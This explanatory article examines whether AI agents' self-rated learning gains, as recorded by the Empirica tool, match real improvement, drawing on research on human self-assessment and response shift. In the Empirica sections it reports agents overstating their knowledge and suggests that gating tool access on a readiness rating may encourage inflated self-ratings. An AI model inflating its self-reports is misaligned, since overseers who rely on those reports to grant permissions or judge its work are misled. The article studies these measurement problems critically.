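# Do AI agents' self-reported learning gains reflect real improvement?

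## What an agent's before-and-after rating measures

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a search function or a command line. Some software has an agent rate its knowledge before and after a task, and uses the difference as a measure of what the agent learned. Teachers and trainers have long asked people for the same two ratings, partly because a questionnaire costs less than a test.

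A self-rating is a number an agent or person gives for their own knowledge, ability or chance of success. The reported gain is the self-rating after the work minus the self-rating before it. The tested gain is the change in the agent's score on a task or quiz marked by someone or something else. Tools that collect these self-ratings rely on the reported gain, usually without a tested gain to compare it with.

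### Empirica's cycle

Empirica, an open-source program by David Van Assche and a small team in Vienna, is a well-documented case. It attaches to coding agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code, and has the agent rate itself on thirteen scales from 0 to 1. The scales include "know" (understanding of the subject), "uncertainty" (explicit doubt), clarity and progress towards the goal. In *Measuring What Your AI Learned*, Van Assche follows one job through the whole cycle. The job is to add code to a web application to check a user's login token before a request goes through.

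1. **Baseline.** The agent submits a "know" of 0.45 and an "uncertainty" of 0.40, with a written reason: it has read the list of routes but has not yet explored the code that handles requests.
2. **Investigation.** It reads the code and logs findings, open questions and dead ends. One dead end is a login library that would have added twelve dependencies.
3. **Readiness check.** The agent rates itself again, now at 0.82 for "know" and 0.15 for "uncertainty". In version 1.5.9 of Empirica it needs at least 0.70 on the first and at most 0.35 on the second, and the software blocks its editing and command tools until it passes. A high rating with nothing in the log also counts as a warning sign.
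4. **Work.** The agent writes the login code and runs unit tests.
5. **Final rating.** It submits 0.90 for "know" and 0.08 for "uncertainty".

Van Assche subtracts the first rating from the last, gets 0.45 for "know", and labels the result "Learned a lot". Most of that rise, 0.37, came before the agent had written any code. *Your AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Van Assche's first post in the series, makes the general claim that the difference between the two ratings is the learning, and calls it a measurement. Version 1.2.4 of Empirica contained a stronger claim, that a rise of 0.30 in "know" meant a 30% gain in knowledge. The scale cannot support that reading, because it has no unit and nothing outside the agent determines what counts as a 0.45.

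Little public evidence supports the thresholds. According to the notes for Empirica version 1.5.9, the scales emerged from more than 600 working sessions, and observation showed that 0.70 and 0.35 reliably predict success. The notes don't include success rates above and below these thresholds. Later releases replaced the fixed values. Version 1.7.6 computes thresholds from earlier calibration data, and version 1.9.2 sets them by subject area and stakes.

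### Comparing the rating with evidence

In a later post, *Grounded Calibration vs Self-Assessment*, Van Assche concedes that the final rating tends to show improvement "regardless of what actually happened", and that without an outside check nobody can tell whether the agent learned or only said it did. Newer versions of the tool therefore compare the final ratings with other evidence. Test results and the number of findings in the log count towards the rating for "know". Results from linters, programs that flag faulty or untidy code, count towards the ratings for coherence and information quality. The number of changed lines counts towards the rating for how much the agent changed.

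In the login example, 42 tests pass and 3 fail, and Van Assche concludes that "know" is probably about 0.75, not 0.90. The source of the 0.75 is unclear, since 42 passes out of 45 is 93% and the post gives no rule for converting a pass rate into a "know" rating.

The same post also includes lightly edited output from a real session. The agent rated itself 0.82 for "know", but the evidence-based score was 0.49. It underrated both its uncertainty (0.15 against 0.28) and the coherence of its work (0.75 against 0.95). The overall calibration score was 0.134, where 0 is perfect, so a reader who saw only that score would have missed the error of 0.33 on "know", the rating that matters most here. Evidence covered 69.2% of the ratings, which would be nine of the thirteen.

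That 0.49 is an estimate too. The sources listed for the session are logged items, a model of the codebase, prose quality, document metrics, source quality and a check on actions, with no test run or linter. Even where tests exist, they are a proxy for knowledge, since they cover only what their writer thought to cover. In Van Assche's example, an agent gets the login code right but never looks at the session store, where a timing fault will break the system under heavy load. Every test may pass even though the agent's understanding of the system is incomplete. A test can also fail for a reason the agent understands well. The log of findings is even weaker evidence, because the agent writes it, and an agent that logs more will look more knowledgeable. Where evidence covers less than 30% of the ratings, as it may in research with no code to run, the software marks the evidence as insufficient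 and keeps the self-rating as unverified.

Claims about learning face a further difficulty because the self-rating is compared with evidence only at the end. Suppose 0.75 is the right figure for the final state in the login example. Subtracting the baseline of 0.45 gives 0.30, but this combines two different measures, since the 0.75 is a score from evidence and the 0.45 is a self-rating. A tested gain would need the same tests, or tests of equal difficulty, at the start and the end.

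Version 1.9.2 has one feature with a sounder basis. The agent states beforehand how likely a given check is to pass, and the software scores the forecast against the result. But the same version also has the agent reason out its own "grounded" state from the evidence, so the agent's judgement affects the number that was meant to check it. None of these posts or release notes reports a trial of agents with and without Empirica, so whether it makes agents more reliable remains open.

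### What learning means when the weights stay fixed

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to input. In most deployed agents, the weights do not change between tasks. *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out that all adaptation must then come from the input: the prompt, the context or a memory outside the model. The context is the text the model can see when it answers, including its own earlier work and ratings. "Learning" can therefore mean several things.

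The simplest kind of gain comes from new material in the context. In the login example, the agent had the relevant code in its context by the time of the readiness check, so it could presumably answer questions about that code that it would have failed an hour before. This gain is real, but it is lost when the session ends, and some of it is lost earlier if the software condenses a long conversation. Van Assche describes agents that, after this happens, go back to assuming things they had already checked.

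Empirica saves the agent's findings and loads a selection of them into the next session, so the agent starts with text it didn't have the first time.

Anyone paying for an agent cares most about whether it does better on later tasks, and there is fairly good evidence that notes can help with this. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran agents on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks, four times each, with a searchable library of about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, the agent could write a rule into an external memory. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% of attempts without the memory and 39.7% with it, when it was shown the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Mistral Large's success rate reached 2.6 times its baseline with these corrections, and 1.6 times when it was told only whether it was right or wrong. However, all three researchers work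 for the company that makes the memory system. The later attempts also repeated the same 97 tasks, so the result is better evidence that agents can retain solutions than that they can handle new problems.

When Mistral Large read the notes that Sonnet 5 had accumulated, its success rate rose by 0.224 over its own baseline, even though it had never done the work itself. Much of the improvement was in the notes, so an agent's self-rating could partly be describing its notes.

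*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) objects to calling any of this "learning". It argues that the agent is the same model in every session, with a larger database to consult, and that only training on its experience would change the model. The paper accepts that better notes can improve performance when the agent has access to them. For interpreting self-ratings, whether this counts as learning matters less than what the agent can consult. A rating of 0.90 may be fair with the code and notes in view but far too high without them, so any claim of a gain should state what the agent could see.

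A single number may not capture what an agent has learned, even when the learning is tested. In *AstronautBench*, Yu and Tian (2026) had an agent with fixed weights play the exploration game *Outer Wilds*, whose world resets about every 22 minutes while the player's knowledge carries over. Over eight rounds, the agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol went from 14.6% to 26.8% correct on 164 questions about the game world. At the end, its recorded play supported only 59 to 68% of those correct answers, depending on which of two AI judges marked them. After the third round it uncovered no new entries in the game's rumour log, but the number of places it had reached rose from 44 to 57 by the end. Yu and Tian ran each condition once, and the model may have known the game from its training. Still, if an agent in that position raised its "know" rating by 0.10, it could be reporting on any of these quantities.

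### The parts of a rating

Here "knowledge" means how well the agent would do on a fixed set of externally marked tasks, expressed on the same 0 to 1 scale as the rating and given the context and notes it has at that moment. A simple additive model then separates a self-rating into parts:

**rating = knowledge − strictness + demand + form + noise**

Strictness is the respondent's internal standard, meaning what they think a given point on the scale requires. A stricter standard lowers the rating for the same knowledge. Demand is the change in the answer caused by what the respondent thinks the questioner wants. Form is the effect of the question's wording, scale, order or position. Noise is the variation in answers when the same respondent is asked the same question in the same state.

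Subtracting the first rating from the second gives:

**reported gain = change in knowledge − change in strictness + changes in demand, form and noise**

The reported gain is the difference between an agent's two ratings, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. If an agent overstates its knowledge by 0.20 both times, the reported gain is still correct. General overconfidence is therefore a smaller threat to a before-and-after comparison than a distortion that changes between the two ratings, which makes the reported gain wrong.

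Response shift is a change in the rater's internal standard between two ratings. The table shows its effect when demand, form and noise are zero.

| Case | Knowledge | Strictness | Self-rating | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard stays put | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard gets stricter | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
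| Standard gets looser | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

In the second case, the agent has learned but its ratings show no gain. The ratings in the third case match those of an agent that improved by 0.20, even though the agent has learned nothing.

The strictness term comes from work on people. *Agentic University* (2026), a study of an AI tutoring system, collected self-ratings from human learners and found in interviews that they judged their learning by different standards. One learner went by the links between concepts and reassessed earlier knowledge after further review. Researchers concerned about changing standards sometimes collect the "before" rating after the work, a method known as the retrospective pretest. No direct test of response shift in AI agents seems to exist, so its role there is a plausible inference. Before an agent opens any files, a high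 "know" rating might require only a grasp of how login code usually works. Once it has read them, the same rating might require knowing how this application treats each kind of user.

Several features of Empirica could affect the other terms. Its documentation glosses the baseline as "What do I know now?" and the final rating as "What did I learn?", and the second question presupposes that there was something to learn. Permission to act depends on the rating at the readiness check, which may encourage inflated ratings. The tool also shows the agent past calibration results. In Van Assche's example, a note inserted before the next baseline corrects for overconfidence by advising more caution with "know". If the note lowered the baseline from 0.55 to 0.45 but no longer affected the final rating, the reported gain, which the tool treats as learning, would rise by 0.10 with no extra learning.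 Whether this happens in practice is unknown.

The developer's own illustration of progress across sessions, in the notes for version 1.5.9, has a related oddity. "Know" rises from 0.40 to 0.65 in the first session and starts the second at 0.70, a gain of 0.05 between sessions with no work to account for it. These are made-up round figures, so they are weak evidence, but a real record with the same pattern would need some explanation other than work on the task.

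Random noise is easier to deal with than consistent bias because averaging over many tasks reduces it. If each rating has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the two errors are independent, the difference between the ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.07 (0.05 times the square root of 2) on a single task. Averaging doesn't remove the bias that arises if the agent always judges itself by a looser standard after the task, or if the final question always leads it to give a higher answer.

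The model has three limits. Ratings stop at 1, so an agent that starts at 0.90 can report a gain of at most 0.10. The terms may also change together, since reading the code could raise both knowledge and strictness. Finally, separating the terms takes information beyond the two ratings. Empirica's 0.45 is equally consistent with a real gain of 0.45 and with a real gain of 0.25 plus 0.10 from a looser standard and 0.10 from increased demand.

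### Calibration and discrimination

Studies of agents' confidence usually examine one kind of self-rating, the agent's stated chance of success on a particular task, and judge it by its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 0.8. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC is 0.5 when the ratings do no better than chance and 1 when they separate the two perfectly.

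Take three agents that each attempt ten tasks, succeed on six and fail on four.

| Agent | Ratings | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 on every task | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 on the six successes, 0.85 on the four failures | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.80 on five tasks (four succeed), 0.40 on five (two succeed) | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of equal ratings, weighted by group size. B's gap is 0.05 on six tasks and 0.85 on four. The AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher rating, with ties counting half. C's successes have the higher rating in 12 of the 24 pairs and tie in 10, which gives an AUROC of 17/24.

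Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help in deciding which results to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any constant prediction equal to the average success rate. B is very overconfident, yet anyone who knew its usual ratings could set a cut-off at 0.90 and catch every failure. C is closer to published results. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for language models on factual questions. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers.

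Empirica's "calibration score" instead measures the distance between self-ratings and evidence-based estimates in one session. Since version 1.6.14, Empirica has also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. A scores 0.24, B 0.29 and C 0.20.

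An agent can score well on one of these measures and still report an inaccurate gain. Suppose that agent B succeeded on only four of the ten tasks before its investigation, and rated each success 0.95 and each failure 0.85, as it did afterwards. Its discrimination would be perfect both times, but its average rating would rise only from 0.89 to 0.91, a reported gain of 0.02, while its success rate rose by 0.20.

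## How well people's self-rated learning matches their test results

How well people's ratings of their own learning match their test scores depends on what counts as a match. A person may have a fair idea of how much they know but a poor idea of how much they have just learned. A class's average self-rating may also be accurate even if every student's own rating is wrong. The four invented learners below show how much the answer can change with the definition of a match.

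| Learner | Test score | Self-rating | Tested gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.80 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. After the course, these learners' ratings correlate with their scores at 0.92, and their average reported gain equals their average tested gain. But the two who learned least report the largest gains, and the correlation between reported and tested gain is −1.

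### Knowing one's level

People's ratings of their current level partly track their performance. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* pooled 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found a correlation of 0.466 between the two. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* found a correlation of 0.32 for tasks more generally. Ward and colleagues cite an earlier review in which the mean correlation was 0.39 but individual results ranged from −0.05 to 0.82. Ratings account for about 22% of the variation in scores in the language studies and 10% in the general ones (the square of each correlation). These figures don't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low overall, because adding the same amount to everyone's rating leaves the correlation unchanged.

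Some of the variation in the correlation between self-ratings and test results comes from how researchers ask for the ratings. In the language studies, the correlation varied with whether learners had explicit criteria for rating themselves and whether they had training. This fits the idea of an internal standard, since learners without criteria have to supply their own.

*Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) is the main review for courses and workplace training. It covers 166 studies and 41,237 learners, of whom 75% were university students, 21% employees and 4% military personnel. Self-ratings correlated moderately with tested learning and more strongly with motivation and satisfaction. Sitzmann and colleagues therefore class self-ratings as a measure of how learners feel about a course, and recommend giving them a more limited role in evaluation.

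The stronger correlation with satisfaction doesn't prove that satisfaction distorts the ratings. It could also arise because learners give both answers on the same questionnaire in the same mood, or because people who learn a lot are pleased about it. In *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, a commentary on the review, Armstrong and Fukami suggest that self-rated learning may be negatively related to real learning, because effective learning is painful. A general negative relationship would conflict with the moderate positive correlation the review found, but the relationship may be negative for particular ways of teaching.

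The commentary also reports that self-ratings correlated most strongly with tests when learners practised rating themselves and received outside feedback, both on the accuracy of their ratings and on their performance. The correlation was also stronger when learners rated their current knowledge than when they rated how much they had gained. Armstrong and Fukami presume that ratings of current knowledge better match what the tests measure. If the test was a final exam, a low correlation with rated gain is unsurprising, because a student who started with a lot of knowledge could score well after learning little.

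According to the same commentary, 43% of studies over the previous decade treated self-ratings as evidence of learning, even though 80% of the studies that evaluated the accuracy of self-ratings judged them inaccurate.

### Knowing how much one has changed

To test fairly whether people know how much they have changed, we have to measure the change itself. The longest debate about this has been in American higher education, because colleges rely on surveys in which students rate how much their studies have improved particular skills. Students report the gain directly, in one answer at the end, whereas Empirica calculates it by subtracting one rating from another.

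Bowman (2010), in *Can 1st-Year College Students Accurately Report Their Learning and Development?*, followed more than 3,000 students through their first year. The study compared how much students said they had gained with changes between two points in time, some measured objectively and some subjectively. Across several outcomes, the correlations were small or virtually zero. Regression results also differed depending on which kind of gain Bowman used, so a college could reach the wrong conclusion about what helps its students.

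The comparison with subjective measures suggests that asking students "how much did you learn?" can give a different answer from subtracting one self-rating from another, even though both rely on the student's own judgement. This matters for agents because Empirica's final question, "What did I learn?", is worded as a question about gain, but the tool treats the answer as a level. If agents read the question the way people might, the result would mix gain and level.

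Part of the weak correlation may come from the tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, with the rest being noise. Subtracting one noisy score from another removes much of the real difference but keeps both sets of noise. If the two tests are equally reliable and have the same spread of scores, and their errors are independent, then:

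**reliability of gain = (reliability of each test − correlation between the tests) ÷ (1 − correlation between the tests)**

When each test has a reliability of 0.80 and the two tests correlate at 0.70, the gain between them has a reliability of only 0.33. Even if students reported their true gains perfectly, their reports would then correlate with the tested gains at about 0.58 (the square root of 0.33). A correlation near zero is much lower, though it could also arise if students hardly differed in how much they had learned.

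Defenders of the surveys cite findings by Gary Pike and others that reported gains differ between academic fields as a theory by the psychologist John Holland predicts. Holland's theory sorts fields into types, such as "Investigative" for biology and "Artistic" for literature, and students should gain most in the abilities that their type of field rewards. The defenders argue that meaningless answers wouldn't fit this pattern.

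Stephen Porter replies in *Self-Reported Learning Gains* (2013) that students can produce this pattern without knowing their gains. To answer accurately, a student would have to recall their ability on arrival, judge their ability now and subtract. Porter argues that students cannot do this and instead construct an answer from whatever relevant beliefs come to mind, which survey researchers call belief sampling. A biology student asked about skill with numbers might remember several statistics assignments, think of biologists as people who handle data, and answer "very much". A literature student would have fewer such memories and give a lower answer. The averages for the two fields would then differ as Holland's theory predicts, even if neither student knew how much they had improved.

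Comparing self-reports with measured learning can decide between the two accounts, whereas differences between fields can't, because both accounts predict them. Porter tested four predictions of the theory on 2006–2009 data from the Wabash National Study, which followed students through college, and found little evidence that the questions measure learning. The defenders' data also omitted two of Holland's types, which include accounting and mechanical engineering. Pike said too few seniors were studying those subjects, but Porter doubts this because the survey had about 416,000 respondents in 2011.

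The critics' papers are not fully independent, since a later paper by Bowman also used the Wabash study, according to The Cavalier Daily (2011). That paper covered more than 2,200 students at 17 colleges who took critical thinking tests in 2006 and 2010. Still, the problem doesn't seem confined to one kind of college. Bowman's *Validity of College Self-Reported Gains at Diverse Institutions* (2011) found some differences by type of institution, but not enough to justify using reported gains as a stand-in for growth at any of them.

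Students may also say they have gained because that seems the right answer. Bowman and Hill (2011) conclude in *Measuring how college affects students* that two things appear to strongly influence first-year students' reports: social desirability, which is the wish to give an answer that others approve of, and a general tendency to report gains whatever the subject. Social desirability belongs to demand in the model from the previous section. The general tendency could inflate every reported gain at once, and a survey of gains alone would not reveal it.

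Porter's account may apply to agents in a modified form. An agent has its earlier rating and a record of its work in its context, so it does not have to rely on memory as a student does. But it could still base its answer on the amount of work it sees, and report a large gain because its log of findings is long. This is an inference from research on people, as are the concerns that an agent might misremember its starting point or change the standard it uses to rate itself.

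### When the average is wrong

Errors in individual reports matter less when they cancel out across a group, but they don't cancel if the way people learn also affects how much they feel they have learned.

The best-known demonstration is *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to two groups for two consecutive classes. In the class on static equilibrium, one group had a polished lecture while the other worked on the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the class on fluids. Both groups received the same handouts, slides and solutions. At the end of each class, the students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question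 test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, so each difference is about half the typical spread. The learning rating was a composite that included students' opinions of the class and the instructor, but the result was nearly identical when the researchers used only the question about learning.

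Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of the gap to fluency, the feeling that something is going smoothly. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively, which the researchers treat as a measure of fluency, rated their learning 0.51 standard deviations higher. Once the analysis included this measure, the type of class no longer predicted felt learning. But the researchers didn't vary fluency independently, so students may have called the instructor effective because they felt they had learned a lot.

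The negative relation in this study is between the averages of two teaching methods, so the students who felt they had learned most within a class did not necessarily learn least. The relation between felt learning and test score was more positive among students with more prior knowledge of physics. Students rated their learning only once, after each class, so the study shows an error in comparing two methods rather than in a before-and-after difference.

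A similar experiment with medical students gave a different result. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) had 146 second-year students attend one lecture and one interactive session, also in random order. The interactive session raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and self-rated learning by 0.56. It may have felt easier than the Harvard classes because students discussed each question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer and had worked in teams the year before, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

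Even here, how much students felt they had learned was a poor guide to how much their test scores improved. Among students with above-median grades, the interactive session raised test scores by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, but raised felt learning by 0.48. Among the lower half, it raised scores by an estimated 0.48 and felt learning by 0.64. A teacher relying on the ratings would have concluded that the session helped both halves of the class a good deal.

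A recent experiment is closer to Empirica's design because it collected self-ratings and test scores before and after the work. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the rooms allowed AI tools. All students took the tests without AI, and almost all returned about a week later. The table shows the averages for students in rooms without AI and the difference that access made.

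| | Self-rating, 0–10 | Test score | Effect of AI on self-rating | Effect of AI on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before studying | 1.56 | 30.6% | – | – |
| After studying | 4.79 | 56.3% | +0.02 | +6.7 points |
| One week later | 3.83 | 49.5% | +0.18 | +5.1 points |

Average self-ratings and test scores moved together over time. While the students without AI were studying, their average self-rating rose by one point for every 8 percentage points they gained on the test. Over the following week, it fell by one point for every 7 percentage points they lost. On average, these students seem to have noticed that they had learned something and then forgotten some of it.

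However, the self-ratings did not reflect the effect of AI. If they had risen with test scores at the rate seen during the study period, an advantage of 6.7 percentage points should have raised the average self-rating by about 0.84, but it rose by only 0.02. Students with access to AI broke the test rules more often, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for up to a third of their advantage, but removing that third would still leave an expected rise of nearly 0.6. All these figures are imprecise because the tests had only five questions on the first day and ten a week later.

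If agents behave like people, their average reported gain might correctly show that they learn something during a task but fail to show which of two agents learns more. A developer who uses reported gains to compare two versions of an agent needs to know which one learns more.

Students with access to AI enjoyed the task more (by 0.66 points on a scale from 0 to 10) but didn't rate their knowledge any higher. This is also some evidence against the view that self-ratings mainly reflect how people feel.

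Contractor and Reyes also asked students how AI had affected, or would have affected, their own scores. Students who were allowed to use AI and those who weren't both guessed that they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly, but the true average was 51%. Those with access estimated AI's effect at 3.8 percentage points, close to the measured 5.1. They had underestimated their level, but this error largely cancelled when they compared two scores, as a constant error does in a before-and-after difference. Students without access had to imagine the effect, and estimated it at 25.2 points.

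In *Can College Students Accurately Assess What Affects Their Learning and Development?*, Bowman and Seifert found much less accuracy when more than 3,000 students judged how teachers and fellow students had affected their development. Diffuse influences over a long period are harder to judge than one tool's effect on one test, which is what the Middlebury students judged. The 3.8 is an average, so individual students could have been far off in either direction.

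## People's changing standards and the retrospective pretest

A course can teach people a subject and also show them how much there is to know about it. Suppose a student with no training in counselling gives herself 4 out of 5 for listening, because she lets her friends talk. After a term of watching skilled counsellors and hearing recordings of her own interviews, she listens much better. But she gives herself a 4 again, because she now expects more of a 4.

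Beginners are especially prone to this kind of response shift. *Retrospective Pretest*, an article on evaluating professional development, attributes the problem to people who "did not know what they did not know" and so lacked the information to judge their starting level.

Howard (1980) pointed out in *Response-Shift Bias* that a control group does not remove the problem. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but only one then takes the course that changes people's standards. If the course raises skill by one point but also makes people rate themselves one point more strictly, the trained and untrained groups will finish with the same average self-rating, and the course will seem to have done nothing.

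In *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training*, trainees improved on objective measures of how they listened and responded, but their self-ratings did not show the improvement. They also rated the quality of their sessions lower than the people they were helping did, which suggests that they applied a strict standard. However, the ratings from the people they helped did not show the improvement either, even though those people had no training that could have changed their standards. Response shift is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The objective measures may have picked up techniques that make little difference to how a conversation feels.

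### Real change, a recalibrated scale and a redefined concept

In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied change in organisations, distinguished three kinds of change between two self-ratings. Alpha change is real change, measured on a scale that keeps its meaning. The student listens better and her rating goes up. In beta change, she recalibrates the scale, so the listening she used to rate a 4 is now a 3. In gamma change, she redefines the concept. She used to think that good listening meant keeping quiet, and now thinks it means checking that she has understood.

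The additive model from the first section covers alpha change, which is the change in knowledge, and beta change, which is the change in strictness, at least when every point on the scale moves by the same amount. A single strictness term describes the change poorly if respondents stretch only part of the scale, for example by reserving 5 for professionals while leaving 1 and 2 where they were.

The model has no term for gamma change. If the student first rated herself on keeping quiet and later on checking her understanding, the difference between the two ratings doesn't measure improvement.

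*The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* therefore argues that a researcher can infer real change only after finding neither gamma nor beta change. It also argues for examining each person's answers, because earlier procedures looked for these changes only in whole groups. If half of a class starts judging themselves more strictly and the other half more leniently, the average standard can stay the same even though every student's reported gain is wrong.

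### The studies by Howard and colleagues

Howard, Ralph and colleagues proposed a remedy in 1979, after five studies that Nimon and Allen (2007) describe in detail in *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest*. The work began with an odd result from an Air Force communication skills course meant to make people less dogmatic. Ratings from before and after the course indicated that participants had become more dogmatic. The researchers interviewed them and found that the course had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start.

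The researchers then ran the course again with two groups. One group rated itself before and after the course. The other gave both ratings afterward, so its "before" rating was a retrospective pretest. The conventional pretest group reported no change, whereas 71% of the retrospective pretest group reported becoming less dogmatic. The two groups' final ratings did not differ significantly, so the disagreement came from their "before" ratings. The only check on accuracy was the participants' written comments, which agreed with the retrospective ratings but were also self-reports.

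The next three studies collected all three ratings from each person, and at least two of them included an outside measure. In one, women who had scored as "highly feminine" on a questionnaire about sex roles were randomly assigned to a control group or to groups that practised skills stereotyped as masculine. Before and after, the researchers coded each woman's spoken responses to eight taped situations. The retrospective pretest differed from the conventional one among the trained women but not in the control group, as expected if training changes standards. Of 12 comparisons between trained and untrained women, 4 were statistically significant (larger than chance alone would usually produce) using conventional gains, and 8 were significant using retrospective gains.

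A general tendency to exaggerate improvement could also produce more significant results, so they don't show that a measure is more accurate. The coded responses are better evidence, because changes in them correlated more highly with the retrospective gains than with the conventional ones. Howard and colleagues advised caution even about these correlations, since gain scores can be unreliable, as the formula in the previous section shows.

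Another of the studies added more self-ratings of assertiveness and sex roles, with similar results. The last followed students through a semester-long course in helping skills. Each student interviewed a volunteer client for half an hour before and after the course, and judges rated the interviews. The judges' ratings and the students' retrospective gains both showed improvement, but the conventional gains showed no overall effect. The judges' ratings support the claim that the students improved, but they can't show whether the retrospective gains were the right size, because the judges and the students used different scales.

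Howard and colleagues also asked these students to recall their original ratings. The recalled ratings were almost identical to the originals and clearly different from the retrospective pretests. So the students remembered their original ratings but now disagreed with them, and many volunteered reasons why those ratings had been wrong.

### What the third rating adds

The additive model shows why the remedy could work and what it assumes. After a course, a person gives a final rating and a retrospective pretest. Assume that they use the same internal standard for both, that form effects are equal, and that averaging over many people removes the noise. Call the remembered level of knowledge minus the true earlier level the recall error. It is negative when people remember themselves as worse than they were. Then:

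**conventional pretest − retrospective pretest = rise in strictness − recall error + (demand in the conventional pretest − demand in the retrospective pretest)**

**final rating − retrospective pretest = real gain − recall error + (demand in the final rating − demand in the retrospective pretest)**

If people recall their earlier level accurately and demand is the same in all three ratings, each equation reduces to the first term on its right-hand side. The drop from the conventional to the retrospective pretest then estimates how much stricter people became, and the final rating minus the retrospective pretest estimates the real gain.

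Suppose a class's average self-rating is 4 before a course and 4.5 after it, and the retrospective pretest is 2.5. The conventional gain is 0.5 and the retrospective gain is 2. The difference of 1.5 estimates how much stricter the students' standards became, though other explanations would also fit these three ratings.

| What happened | Real gain | Rise in strictness | Recall error | Demand (before, after, retrospective) |
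|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards rose | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| People remembered themselves as worse than they were | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Both, in equal parts | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0, 0, 0 |
| People learned nothing but expected and wanted to show progress | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0, +0.50, −0.50 |

The retrospective pretest adds one rating but also two unknowns, the recall error and the demand effect on the new question. No analysis of the three ratings alone can distinguish these rows.

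Demand effects also bias the two methods differently. A person who always wants to seem competent inflates the conventional pretest and the final rating alike, so the error cancels when we subtract. With a retrospective pretest, a person who wants to seem improved has a reason to lower the pretest and raise the final rating, and both errors inflate the measured gain.

The assumption of a common standard can also fail. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* examined how patients arrived at their answers to questions about their health and quality of life. Their thinking generally differed more between the final rating and the retrospective pretest, which they gave close together, than between the conventional pretest and the final rating. When they looked back, they also often described their earlier condition differently and had a different period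 in mind. Questions about health may leave more room for interpretation than questions about a defined skill, but the result undermines the idea that asking two questions together is enough to make people apply one standard.

### Remembering the past or working it out

The best-known evidence of recall error comes from Conway and Ross (1984), *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*. They randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list, and had everyone rate their skills at the start. After the course, both groups tried to recall those first ratings. Students who had taken the course recalled their ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list made no systematic error. The course group also reported more improvement and expected better grades, but their grades were no better than the waiting-list group's.

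A change of standard does not easily explain this, because Conway and Ross asked students what they had said, not what they would say now. A student who remembers giving a 4 can report it, however strict their standard has become. Response shift could have affected the answers only if students forgot their original rating and reconstructed it using their new standard. Even so, there is no sign in the grades of the large hidden improvement that a retrospective pretest is supposed to recover.

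In a 1989 paper, Ross explained such results by what he called implicit theories of change. He proposed that people often construct their past from the present. They note how they are now, consider whether that attribute tends to change and what might have changed it, and infer how they used to be. A student who has just finished a study-skills course and assumes that such courses work will infer that their skills were worse before it. The student may fully believe this, so a promise of anonymity would not necessarily correct the answer.

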